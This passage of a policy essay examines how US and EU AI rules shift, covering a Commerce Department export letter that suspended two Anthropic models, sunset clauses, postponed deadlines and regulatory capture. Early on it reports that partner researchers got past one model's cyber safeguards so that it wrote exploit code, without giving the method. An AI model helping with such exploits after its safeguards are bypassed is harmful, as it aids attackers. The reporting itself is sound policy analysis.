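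The reversal also removed the only published category for controlling a model's weights. Thirteen months later, the department used a private letter to restrict an AI model.

### The letter of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on Tuesday 9 June. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for defending computer systems. At 5:21 p.m. that Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The requirement also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

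Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company objected to the recall of a model it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a single company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains that such a letter takes effect at once and lets the department avoid the delay of public comment. The department has often used these letters to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, and public rules have followed many of them. Just Security calls the breadth of the letter to Anthropic unprecedented.

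The letter also threatened civil and criminal penalties but gave no basis for the restrictions, according to News Times (2026), which cited a copy seen by Bloomberg News. Anthropic therefore had to obey before it knew exactly what the government thought was wrong.

### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

Lutnick cited two legal powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets the department require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. But the order applied to all foreign nationals, including those with no connection to such services. Mayer Brown found no precedent for a worldwide requirement on these grounds, although it thought the models' reported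 hacking abilities gave the government's concern some factual basis.

Lawyers also disagree about whether using a model remotely is an export. A person who uses Fable sends text to a server and gets text back, while the weights stay on the server. The Commerce Department had issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export, and those opinions were still on its website. In January 2026 the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought the department lacked this power.

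The department could reply that foreign developers can copy a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers (distillation). The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says this probably wouldn't persuade a court. Experts can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the export rules don't treat showing that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Rozenshtein sees a stronger argument for the government. Some of a model's answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might themselves count as controlled technology. But to justify banning all foreign access, the department would have to show that the safeguards didn't reliably block those answers.

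A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. Such a decision is harder to challenge than an ordinary rule, because the export control statute exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act. That Act requires the public comment period and lets courts review decisions for arbitrariness, as they did in *State Farm*, *Fox* and *Regents*. Without it, the challenger can argue mainly that officials went beyond the statute or violated the Constitution.

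The export statute has some procedure of its own for emerging technologies. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), four members of Congress from both parties, including the FRONTIER Act's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, asked whether Lutnick had followed that procedure. They also asked what evidence he had, whether other models had the same abilities, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction lifted.

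### Two accounts of the danger

Rozenshtein reports the government's side as told by David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. In Sacks's account, a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards, and this could help someone operate a cyberweapon. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Sacks said it used export controls as a last resort when the company refused.

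Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which revealed minor software flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. In Anthropic's own tests, less capable models found the same flaws, and all eight models it tried could write the same code.

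The public evidence doesn't settle who was right. Anthropic had an obvious interest in its own test results, though it says government researchers also judged the safeguards extraordinarily strong. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a single-source report that officials also worried that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said nobody had raised this with the company. Some observers suspected retaliation, because the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order.

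Part of the disagreement is about which test the government should apply. Hoefer distinguishes between restricting a model only if it adds to what adversaries can already do and restricting any model with a dangerous ability. Anthropic's defence works only under the first test. The second is easier to defend than its critics admit, because nobody can take back a dangerous ability once it has spread. A developer could plan for either test, but the government had not said which it was using.

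### The terms on which the models returned

Lutnick partly lifted the controls on 26 June, allowing a list of approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick's letter saying that Anthropic had also committed to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases. The department withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable was available again the next day.

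*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that, in return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to cooperate on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. More specifically, the company says it promised the government early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious ways around those safeguards, staff and computing power for joint research, and help with a voluntary industry standard. It also trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time but stops harmless programming requests more often.

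Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick said these weeks were meant to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. He kept the option of restoring the controls if Anthropic broke its promises or if circumstances changed. Almost anything could count as a change in circumstances, so Anthropic can't be sure that keeping its promises will be enough.

The episode resembles the hold-up problem, since the government obtained new commitments after Anthropic had paid to develop and release the models. Anthropic had also let government testers try the models and had doubled its safeguards staff in the month before the launch. A developer has less reason to take these precautions if it expects to lose access to the market anyway. However, the order produced a better filter and closer cooperation within 18 days, far faster than ordinary rulemaking could have. Safety work also had some value to the company,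 since the models returned partly because Anthropic improved their safeguards.

Other companies had to prepare for similar treatment. On 26 June OpenAI said that, at the government's request, it would release its GPT-5.6 models first to a small group of partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the process wasn't quite what the company considered optimal. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advised businesses to find every tool that used an advanced model, check which foreign employees had access and prepare for restrictions on other models. These steps would help a business cope with another sudden order, but they wouldn't make any AI model safer.

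### Where the procedure stops

The case for fixed rules rests on a broader claim than the evidence supports. When officials act through procedure, companies usually get a warning, reasons and a chance to go to court, even if policy swings from one president to the next. But Anthropic got no written reasons and none of the public notice that a rule change requires, and it could have gone to court only after shutting off its models. The studies of rulemaking and litigation cover hundreds of decisions, while one letter can't show how often this will happen. It does show that the protections those studies measure can be missing when a company has the most at stake.

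Procedural limits are likely to be missing again. The Administrative Procedure Act exempts military and foreign affairs matters from public comment, and governments increasingly treat advanced AI as a matter of national security. An agency can therefore restrict AI through a legal route with few such limits, even if a similar domestic safety rule would require the full procedure. The FRONTIER Act would close some of these routes by requiring officials to use its time-limited emergency orders instead.

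The Commerce Department could also limit its own discretion without waiting for Congress. Mayer Brown suggests that it publish a control stating which technical features of a model cause concern, so that all developers could see whether they were likely to need a licence. The Interior Department limited its discretion over procedure in 1958, when it adopted a policy of inviting public comment on its rules whenever feasible, even though it believed that most of them were legally exempt. In 1971 it told its officials to make exceptions sparingly.

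## Whether expiry dates and postponements weaken commitments

Even without an agency's involvement, a legislature can unsettle companies' plans by giving a law an end date or moving a date that companies were preparing for. A sunset clause schedules a law's expiry. A scheduled review requires officials to examine the law on a set date, but the law stays in force whatever they find. An unscheduled delay postpones a duty already enacted. A company deciding whether to invest can find the date of an expiry or review in the law, but it can only guess whether a delay will come.

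### Why legislatures write laws that end

Gersen (2007) points out in *Temporary Legislation* that temporary and permanent laws differ only in what happens if the legislature does nothing. The difference matters because passing any bill is hard. The US Constitution limits army funding to two years at a time, and Alexander Hamilton defended the limit because it would make Congress regularly debate the need for an army and vote on it in public. Gersen thinks temporary laws are especially suitable for newly recognised risks, because legislators will know more about the risks when the law comes up for renewal. But he doubts part of Hamilton's argument, since legislators may pass a temporary law more readily and examine it less carefully when they renew it.

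In *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, Dickinson and Frazier (2025) say they would prefer courts to handle most AI harms under existing law, such as liability for defective products. They want each rule in any AI statute to expire unless its supporters can show that it reduces risk. ICLE, a law and economics research centre, also recommends expiry dates and periodic reviews for future AI regulations.

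An end date may also help a bill to pass. Fagan and Bilgel (2015), in *Sunsets and federal lawmaking*, studied bills in the US Congress of 2007 to 2008 and estimated that a sunset clause raises a bill's chance of passing by 60 per cent on average. Legislators may add sunsets to bills that are already in trouble, which would distort a simple comparison, so Fagan and Bilgel used differences in how many children legislators had. They assumed that this number affects whether a bill gets a sunset but does not otherwise affect its chance of passing. That assumption is hard to check, so the size of the effect is uncertain. If the effect is real, the alternative to a temporary AI safety rule may often be no rule at all, which would give companies even less reason to invest in safeguards.

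### Who benefits when a law needs renewing

Kysar (2011), in *Lasting Legislation*, argues for a presumption against temporary laws. As each expiry date approaches, legislators can extract more support from interest groups that want the law renewed. Temporary laws also make planning harder for everyone they affect. Kysar doubts that renewal debates improve decisions much, because lobbying often keeps lawmakers from using what they have learned.

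Most of Kysar's evidence comes from taxes. In the early 1990s, fewer than two dozen minor US tax provisions were due to expire. A congressional list for 2009 to 2020 had 251, with 69 due to expire in 2010. The number grew partly because temporary tax cuts look cheaper under Congress's budget rules. An AI safety duty gains no such advantage from being temporary. Kysar also accepts that the case against sunsets is weaker for emergency or experimental laws. Fagan and Faure (2011), in *The Role of Lawmakers, Lobbyists, and Scholars in the Normative Evaluation*, reply that Kysar's argument is compelling for tax, but that in other areas the choice to use a sunset depends on many other factors.

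A company with an expiring tax break needs Congress to act, while a company with an expiring safety duty needs Congress to do nothing. Suppose a safety rule has an 80 per cent chance of support from each of the House, the Senate and the president, independently. If the rule is temporary, it needs the support of all three to be renewed and has only a 51 per cent chance. If it is permanent, opponents need all three to repeal it, and with a 20 per cent chance at each they succeed less than 1 per cent of the time. Real votes are not independent, but a sunset still favours whoever prefers the situation after the law ends.

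### Wind farms and an expiring tax credit

The best-known evidence on investment under expiring laws comes from American wind power. Since 1992 wind farms have received a federal tax credit for the electricity they produce in their first ten years. Congress usually renewed the credit for only a year or two at a time, and let it lapse in 1999 and at the end of 2001, 2003 and 2012. In the year after each lapse, new installations fell by 93, 73, 77 and 92 per cent respectively.

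The 2012 lapse lasted only until 2 January 2013, when the president signed a renewal. Installations still fell from about 13,000 megawatts in 2012 to about 1,100 in 2013. Wind farms take a long time to plan, and developers had stopped ordering turbines months earlier because they didn't know whether the credit would be renewed. The renewal therefore came too late for most projects that could have opened in 2013.

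The falls overstate how much investment the country lost, because developers had rushed to finish projects before the deadline. Installations averaged about 7,000 megawatts a year over 2012 and 2013, roughly the same as in 2011. Much of the effect was on when projects were built, although the swings still hurt turbine factories and their workers.

In December 2015 Congress extended the credit for several years and set out in advance how it would shrink. Developers then installed between about 7,000 and 9,000 megawatts of wind capacity in each year from 2016 to 2019, and nearly 17,000 in 2020. Cheaper turbines also contributed, but investment did not collapse even though everyone knew the subsidy would end. Short renewals and late decisions seem to have done more harm than having an end date.

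Legislators can also bring forward a distant end date. In 2022 Congress promised tax credits for new clean power into the 2030s. In July 2025 it required new wind projects to start construction by 4 July 2026 or begin operating by the end of 2027 to qualify. Developers who had bought land and started the permit process for later projects lost the subsidy they had planned on.

This evidence applies to AI only by analogy. A wind farm that qualified for the credit kept it for ten years, even if Congress ended the scheme the following month. Owners of Spain's solar plants had no such security. An AI developer that complied with a temporary safety duty wouldn't have it either, because its competitors could stop paying for safeguards as soon as the duty ended. A legislature could come closer to the wind credit by giving developers a benefit that outlasts the law, such as protection from certain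 lawsuits over models they had properly tested while the law was in force.

### What happened to the states' sunset laws

In 1976 Colorado passed the first general sunset law for state agencies, and about 35 other states followed within roughly five years. These laws close an agency on a set date unless the legislature renews it, usually after staff or auditors review its work. By 1990 about a dozen states had repealed or suspended their sunset laws. The reviews took up a lot of legislators' time, and the boards and professions under review lobbied to keep what they had.

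Early sunset reviews closed roughly one agency in five, and many of those were minor. The Cato Institute's *Sunrises without Sunsets* (1995) concluded that sunset provisions had not been very effective and would do little to slow the growth of regulation. According to a Mercatus Center summary of research by the economists Brian Baugus and Feler Bose, the provisions give a legislature more influence over what an agency does, because being able to let the agency close is a credible veto. On this account, a review can succeed even if the agency survives, because the legislature may have made the agency change.

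For a regulated company, most of these expiry dates therefore worked more like reviews. If an AI rule also had an 80 per cent chance of surviving each expiry date, two dates would be enough to stop the firm in the earlier example from building its safeguards. The comparison is loose, though, because a state licensing board has little in common with a national AI law.

A legislature can require a review without threatening to end the rule. Frazier's *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI* describes reviews with very different results. From 2001 to 2006, nine US federal agencies reviewed more than 1,300 regulations and changed very few. A later study of hundreds of reviews by 22 agencies found that officials revised, clarified or removed text 90 per cent of the time. That figure combines small clarifications with repeals, which affect a company's investment very differently. Still, it shows that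 officials can update rules without being forced to by an expiry date.

Frazier prefers sunset clauses where legislators will accept them, but warns that a vague one leaves companies guessing whether the law will last. The remedy is to publish the criteria for renewal in advance and pay for someone to evaluate the law. A company could then estimate the law's chances of renewal from the same evidence the legislature uses. It would still have to guess at the politics, which can prevent renewal even when few people oppose the law.

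### A cybersecurity law that lapsed

Expiry dates have made the legal protections in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 less dependable. The act protects companies from antitrust claims and some other lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats. Congress passed it for ten years and let it expire on 30 September 2025, at the start of a government shutdown. Six weeks later, Congress revived it as part of a funding deal, but only until the end of January 2026. Another funding law extended it to the end of September. In June, DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) noted that the protections would then expire again.

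According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), political objections to the government's cybersecurity agency helped delay a long-term renewal of the law. The delay had little to do with whether the law was working. The expiry date gave the agency's critics something to bargain with, although the law mainly protected companies. This is close to what Kysar predicted, except that the pressure came from politicians with a separate grievance rather than an industry seeking favours.

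Companies kept their protection for information they had shared before the lapse. But a company that had built a sharing programme expecting the law to last had to decide whether to continue it without protection. The lapse lasted six weeks, which is too short to show how it affected long-term investment. The episode shows that a law can lapse even when its renewal has broad support.

The Great American AI Act, the June 2026 discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, would have extended the cybersecurity law to 2035 but put a much shorter time limit on its own most disputed provision.

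### Three years without state laws

The draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Zweifel-Keegan notes in *A view from DC* that states could apparently still have regulated how people use AI. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) that the time limit is meant to force Congress to stay engaged as the technology and the case law change.

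The time limit applied to the part of the bill that companies wanted most, the override of state laws. The section-by-section summary from Obernolte's office gives an end date for the override but none for developers' duties to publish safety frameworks and submit to audits. After three years, developers would still have had the federal duties and might have had to meet state ones again too. That gave them a reason to cooperate with Congress on a longer-term law, and made it risky to dismantle whatever they had built to comply with state laws.

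One of those laws, California's AB 2013, requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. A company that had already set up a system for this would no longer have needed it, but might have needed it again in 2029 or 2030. A competitor that had put off the work would have saved money for at least three years. Trahan's office defended overriding the law on the grounds that it applies to small and open-source developers as well as the largest companies. Critics of the override were more worried about what states would be unable to do in the meantime. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation told Roll Call that it would be a "generational mistake", because states had protected the public when Congress had failed to act.

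Earlier federal limits of this kind have tended to last much longer than planned. The Center for American Progress says that supporters of overriding state AI laws often cite the Internet Tax Freedom Act, which it describes as a much narrower law with an expiry date. Congress passed the act in 1998 as a three-year ban on state taxes on internet access, then renewed the ban repeatedly and made it permanent in 2016.

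Commercial spaceflight followed a similar course. A 2004 law barred most federal safety rules for space passengers so that regulators could first learn from real flights. ICLE praises the law and says it gave investors a stable environment. The ban was originally due to end in 2012, but Congress has extended it several times, most recently to 2028.

In both cases an industry benefited from the temporary ban and had a strong interest in renewing it. AI developers would have had the same interest, so they might reasonably have expected the three years to become ten. Two cases can't establish a general rule, and the cybersecurity law shows that industry support doesn't always secure a renewal. But a sunset probably limits a company's protection less than it appears to, and may limit a company's duty more.

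The time limit fit poorly with the durable framework that the sponsors had called for in Bloomberg Government, and they introduced the FRONTIER Act without it in July. The text from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) set no end date for its override of state laws. This would have made developers' position more predictable, but it would also have removed the need for Congress to vote again on whether the federal rules were good enough to replace the states' own. Trahan's later revision avoids this choice by leaving stronger state laws in place.

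### Europe says no, then yes

The EU gave companies no comparable warning that its high-risk deadline might move. In early July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act's main duties. They said unclear and overlapping rules were making it harder for European businesses to compete. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause and no grace period. Less than five months later, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which eventually moved the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

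A company that believed the spokesman and started work in July 2025 would have lost money compared with one that waited. It might have hired staff and paid for risk assessments more than two years before it needed them. By contrast, the companies that signed the letter got much of what they asked for. That gives others a reason to spend money on lobbying when the next deadline approaches, even if the EU had good reasons to postpone this one.

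Defenders of the delay had a reasonable argument. The technical standards were late, so a company that built safeguards in 2026 might have had to replace them once the standards appeared. But lawmakers could have reduced the harm to companies that started early, for example by promising to accept their existing assessments for a few years after the new deadline. The later start mostly increased that harm, because of the grace period for systems already on the market.

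A sunrise clause, which keeps a law from taking effect until the government is ready to enforce it, could have prevented much of the surprise. Frazier recommends sunrise clauses for AI laws and gives the example of California's privacy agency, which missed its rulemaking deadlines and ended up with a court-imposed extension. If the original AI Act had tied its duties to the publication of standards, companies could have followed the standards bodies' progress instead of guessing what politicians would do.

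The Commission's first version of the Omnibus was partly a sunrise clause, under which rules start to apply once a condition is met, but by then companies had already planned around a fixed date. The condition must also be hard for companies to manipulate. Industry experts help write European technical standards, so a sunrise clause with no final date could have given some of them a reason to work slowly.

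### Colorado's disappearing duties

Colorado delayed its AI law and eventually replaced it with a different one. The original law, SB 24-205, passed in May 2024 and required developers of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, for instance in hiring, lending and housing. These duties were to begin on 1 February 2026. Governor Jared Polis signed the bill with reservations and urged legislators to improve it before then, so companies had reason to doubt from the start that it would take effect unchanged.

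Legislators failed to agree on changes, and in August 2025 they moved the start date to 30 June 2026. Those who wanted more time said the law was too broad and would be expensive for small businesses and public bodies. In May 2026, the state repealed the law and replaced it with a narrower one that starts on 1 January 2027. The new law drops the general duty of reasonable care and the requirement for impact assessments. It focuses on telling people when an automated system influences an important decision about them and letting them challenge the result.

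The companies that took Colorado's legislature most seriously, and prepared early for its original law, lost more than those that prepared for the EU's deadline. European companies can still use most of their work when the duties begin, while a Colorado company may have paid for impact assessments that state law will never require. Some of that work may still help it find discrimination that other laws prohibit. If the original law was badly designed, as its critics argued, making every company comply would have wasted more money than the repeal did.

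### What companies learn from a missed date

A known expiry date mainly discourages investments that would pay off only after it. For example, safeguards might cost 100 and bring a company 30 a year under a rule that ends after five years. A company that builds them on the first day receives 150. If it waits two years, it receives only 90, less than the safeguards cost, so it won't build them. Companies that invest early aren't misled, because they know when the rule will end.

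Now suppose the rule has no end date but the safeguards wear out after five years. The company buys them just before the rule is due to start, and the government then postpones it by two years. The safeguards bring in nothing during the delay and 90 afterwards, so the company loses 10. It would have made 50 if the government had kept the original date.

A postponement can also change how companies treat the next deadline. In the biometrics example at the start, preparing early was worthwhile only if the deadline had at least a 62.5 per cent chance of holding. A company may not know whether its government is strict and postpones one deadline in ten, or lenient and postpones half of them. If it considers both equally likely, it gives the deadline a 70 per cent chance of holding and prepares. After one postponement, the government is five times as likely to be lenient as strict, and the next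 deadline has only about a 57 per cent chance of holding, so the company waits.

An expiry on the announced date gives companies no reason to revise their opinion in this way, because the government has done what it said it would. A postponement for a reason that outsiders can check should do less damage than one that follows a lobbying campaign. With the EU's delay, companies could see both that the standards were late and that the Commission had changed its position after businesses complained.

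A known expiry date is therefore likely to weaken a commitment less than an unannounced postponement, if the law lasts long enough for companies to recover their costs and the legislature decides on renewal well before the end. A two-year sunset with a last-minute vote could easily be worse than a single short delay. The wind figures support the point about timing, but they concern a subsidy rather than a legal duty. The evidence on AI duties so far is limited to changed dates and companies' public statements, which don't show how much companies had spent on safeguards or whether they will now prepare later. The first real test in Europe will come in 2027, when companies have to decide how seriously to take the December deadline.

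## Whether discretion leads to capture

Businesses had complained about Europe's high-risk deadline before the EU moved it, and a regulator with the power to revise its rules will hear such complaints constantly. If it usually gives way, its rules will only get weaker. Suppose officials review a safety duty every two years and remove a tenth of what remains each time. After five reviews, 59 per cent of the duty is left. Companies would soon notice the pattern, and one that had built safeguards for the full duty at the start would have overpaid. Regulatory capture can therefore weaken a commitment while making policy easier to predict.

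### Why a small industry can outlobby the public

The best-known theory of capture comes from the economist George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires its regulation and benefits most from it, because a policy that matters a great deal to a few companies may matter little to any one voter.

Suppose an exemption from safety testing saves five AI developers €20 million each and does 100 million people €2 of expected harm each. The public loses twice as much as the developers gain. But each developer has good reason to spend millions on lobbying, while a citizen would lose more than €2 worth of time just by reading the proposal. ProMarket (2021) traces this part of the argument to the economist Mancur Olson, who thought that compact groups organise more easily than large, scattered ones. Stigler added that a politician who refuses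 favours to ten industries makes ten determined enemies, and can't win office with only the votes of people who mildly object to each favour.

Flexible rules make the imbalance between large companies and the public worse. The public has to pay attention again at every review, whereas a large company employs people to do so all year.

The industries Stigler described often wanted more regulation, provided it kept out competitors. When Stigler wrote, the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not let a single new major airline start since 1938. A large AI developer might similarly welcome tests that its smaller rivals couldn't afford. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also warns of pressure from outside the industry, because it predicts that AI will threaten lawyers, media companies and health care providers, all of whom could press a central regulator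 to protect them.

Capture of the kind Stigler emphasised could therefore lead a regulator to tighten its rules. But in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) describe another kind, "corrosive" capture, in which companies get rules weakened or left unenforced. In the book's conclusion, *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, they think this kind is probably now much more common.

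### What companies know and officials don't

Regulators also depend on companies for information. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, working paper 1988, journal article 1991) models a legislature that relies on an agency to find out a company's true costs. The agency doesn't always succeed. It can't fake evidence, but it can hide what it has learned and say it found nothing.

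Let Δ be what the agency's silence is worth to the company. Rewarding officials is inefficient, because bribes are illegal and favours are worth less to them than cash, so giving them a benefit of 1 costs the company 1 + λ. The most they can gain by staying silent is then

Δ / (1 + λ)

and the legislature has to reward them by at least this much for reporting the truth. If silence is worth 12 to the company and λ is 0.5, the reward must be at least 8. If the legislature reduces the value of silence to 6, a reward of 4 is enough.

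Laffont and Tirole's main conclusion is that a legislature worried about capture should reduce what companies have at stake in the agency's findings. An AI law could do this by adding duties gradually as a model becomes more dangerous, so that no single test result determines whether a developer faces all of them. But a company with less at stake also has less reason to perform well, and in the model it makes less effort to cut its costs.

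Dependence on companies' information can bias a rule in their favour even if nobody receives a favour. If an agency is too strict as often as it is too lenient, and only the companies have the data to prove it wrong, they will point out the cases where it was too strict, and honest officials will correct only those. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) considers AI especially prone to capture because the technology changes quickly, a few companies hold most of the resources, and policymakers need those companies' expertise. However, Moss and Carpenter cite work by the political scientist Nolan McCarty showing that officials in complex fields may favour an industry simply because they need its information. The public may still be better off than under a ban or no regulation.

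Officials may also hope to work for the industry later. Laffont and Tirole quote a former US assistant secretary of defense's warning that officers who controlled contractors too firmly could damage their second careers. An AI official who wants an industry job could interpret an open-ended standard in a company's favor, and outsiders would find this harder to detect than a failure to apply a fixed numerical threshold. But banning officials from taking industry jobs later would make it harder to recruit experts, and some officials may impress future employers by finding problems that others missed.

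### What counts as proof

These mechanisms are plausible, but people often infer capture from an industry's success alone. Carpenter and Moss argue that a claim of capture should define the public interest in a way that others could dispute, and show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest. It should also show that the industry intended this shift and did enough to cause a substantial part of it.

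Many famous examples of capture are not fully proven. In 1892 Richard Olney, a lawyer who soon became US attorney general, wrote to a railway president advising him not to seek the repeal of the law that created the new railway regulator. Olney expected the regulator to adopt the railways' view and thought it could protect them from hostile laws. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since, but Carpenter and Moss point out that Olney was only making a prediction. Even for the Civil Aeronautics Board, probably the strongest American case, they find the proof of the airlines' intent and influence incomplete.

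Moss and Carpenter describe research that weakens other examples:

- In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to make more frequencies available for broadcasting, supposedly to protect existing stations. Researchers found no evidence that the stations had applied improper pressure, and listeners and manufacturers supported the decision too.
- The regulator of offshore drilling before the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill did face industry pressure, but voters and legislators had also pushed it to favour the industry and had given it conflicting goals.
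- In mine safety, the agency's political leaders and public attention to accidents affected enforcement beyond anything the industry did.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture from strong. Capture is weak if the public is still better off with the rule than without it, and strong if the public would be better off with no rule. A rule with benefits of 100 and costs of 40 is worth keeping even if capture reduces its value by 25, though the public would gain more from a better rule. Abolishing it would make sense only if capture reduced its value by more than 60. They suspect that such strong capture is rare.

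Proof of intent is hard to find because companies seldom write down that they want to harm the public. Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard, which requires such proof, may miss some real cases of capture. The standard is more useful to a historian deciding whether an agency was captured than to a legislature deciding how to set one up, because the legislature can reasonably remove an obvious conflict of interest before anyone has proved that it did harm.

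### Auditors who work for the plants they audit

Two field experiments in the Indian state of Gujarat tested such arrangements. The state required highly polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measured their pollution three times a year and reported to the regulator. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly chose about half of 473 plants and worked with the regulator to change this system for them.

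At these plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated a fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000. The other plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

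Under the ordinary system, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to make such a false report. The plants responded by cutting pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

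Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the difference can't be due to choosing more honest firms. Gujarat already had safeguards on paper. It certified auditors, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could remove auditors who cheated. But an auditor could still win business through what Duflo and colleagues call "a reputation for leniency". Plants in the ordinary system paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant, which suggests that many auditors skipped some measurements.

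The experiment introduced all the changes together, so it can't show which mattered most. It supports strict rules on who chooses and pays an auditor, but it doesn't show how much freedom to give the regulator's own staff.

### Inspectors who choose where to go

The same regulator also sent its own inspectors to factories. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of plants, and the regulator had to assign the extra visits at random. These plants complied only slightly more. In the 2014 version of the study, Duflo and colleagues reported that the plants were more than twice as likely to be inspected and cited for breaking pollution standards, so the extra visits did take place.

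This is probably because the additional inspectors went to the wrong plants. When officials chose which plants to visit, half of the plants got less than one visit a year, while those they expected to be dirtiest might get ten. The random visits found fewer extreme polluters. Duflo and colleagues estimate, using a model based partly on the experiment, that the inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have. The officials achieved this even though they had poor information about how much each plant polluted.

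The threefold difference comes from simulations, so it is less certain than the results for auditors. The study also didn't measure whether officials weakened any standards. Still, if inspectors had mainly used their freedom to protect bad polluters, random visits should have done better than the ones they chose. A plant just above the limit had some reason to relax. In the working paper, Duflo and colleagues estimated from 10,000 contacts between plants and the regulator that the costs of regulation fell largely on extremely polluting plants.

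An AI law could combine these lessons by letting officials decide which models to examine most closely, while stopping developers from choosing who examines them. Officials would still need a way to find out about developers they had no reason to suspect.

### Boeing employees who approved Boeing aircraft

The United States has gone further than Gujarat by letting manufacturers' own staff make regulatory decisions. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises some employees of aircraft companies to approve parts of a design on its behalf because it has too few engineers to check everything. Boeing employees did much of this work for the 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading.

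In September 2020, majority staff of the House transportation committee reported that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, a delay the pilot found could be catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about this and didn't report it. In a 2016 company survey, 39 per cent of the authorised employees who replied said they had perceived undue pressure. The investigators also found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against the agency's own technical experts.

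Some people blamed delegation, but an expert committee set up by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that it was effective and that the FAA should keep using it. Without the companies' staff, the FAA would need far more engineers, and the staff's knowledge of the aircraft is useful for safety as well as for their employers.

Boeing's case comes closer to Carpenter and Moss's standard than most. Few people would dispute that the public interest lies in safe aircraft, and Boeing had a clear motive to avoid expensive pilot training because it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator time. In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, the company admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for training requirements. That is strong evidence of intent and effect in one decision, but officials who believe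 a lie have not necessarily come to favour the industry. The FAA managers who overruled their own experts may have come to favour it, though their reasons are unclear from the record.

### AI evaluators who could compete to be lenient

The dispute over Anthropic's draft bill, which would let AI evaluators certify themselves, involves a similar conflict of interest. According to Stanciuc, developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result, and evaluators would have to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent risk within 72 hours. Charlie Bullock of LawAI objected that, without licensing, evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

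The Gujarat results support Bullock's concern and suggest licensing wouldn't be enough to address it. Gujarat certified its auditors, and they still filed false reports. The FRONTIER Act would license its verifiers, but developers would still hire them. Even if developers were banned from paying for a good result, verifiers would have a strong incentive to give one if the developer could hire someone else next time.

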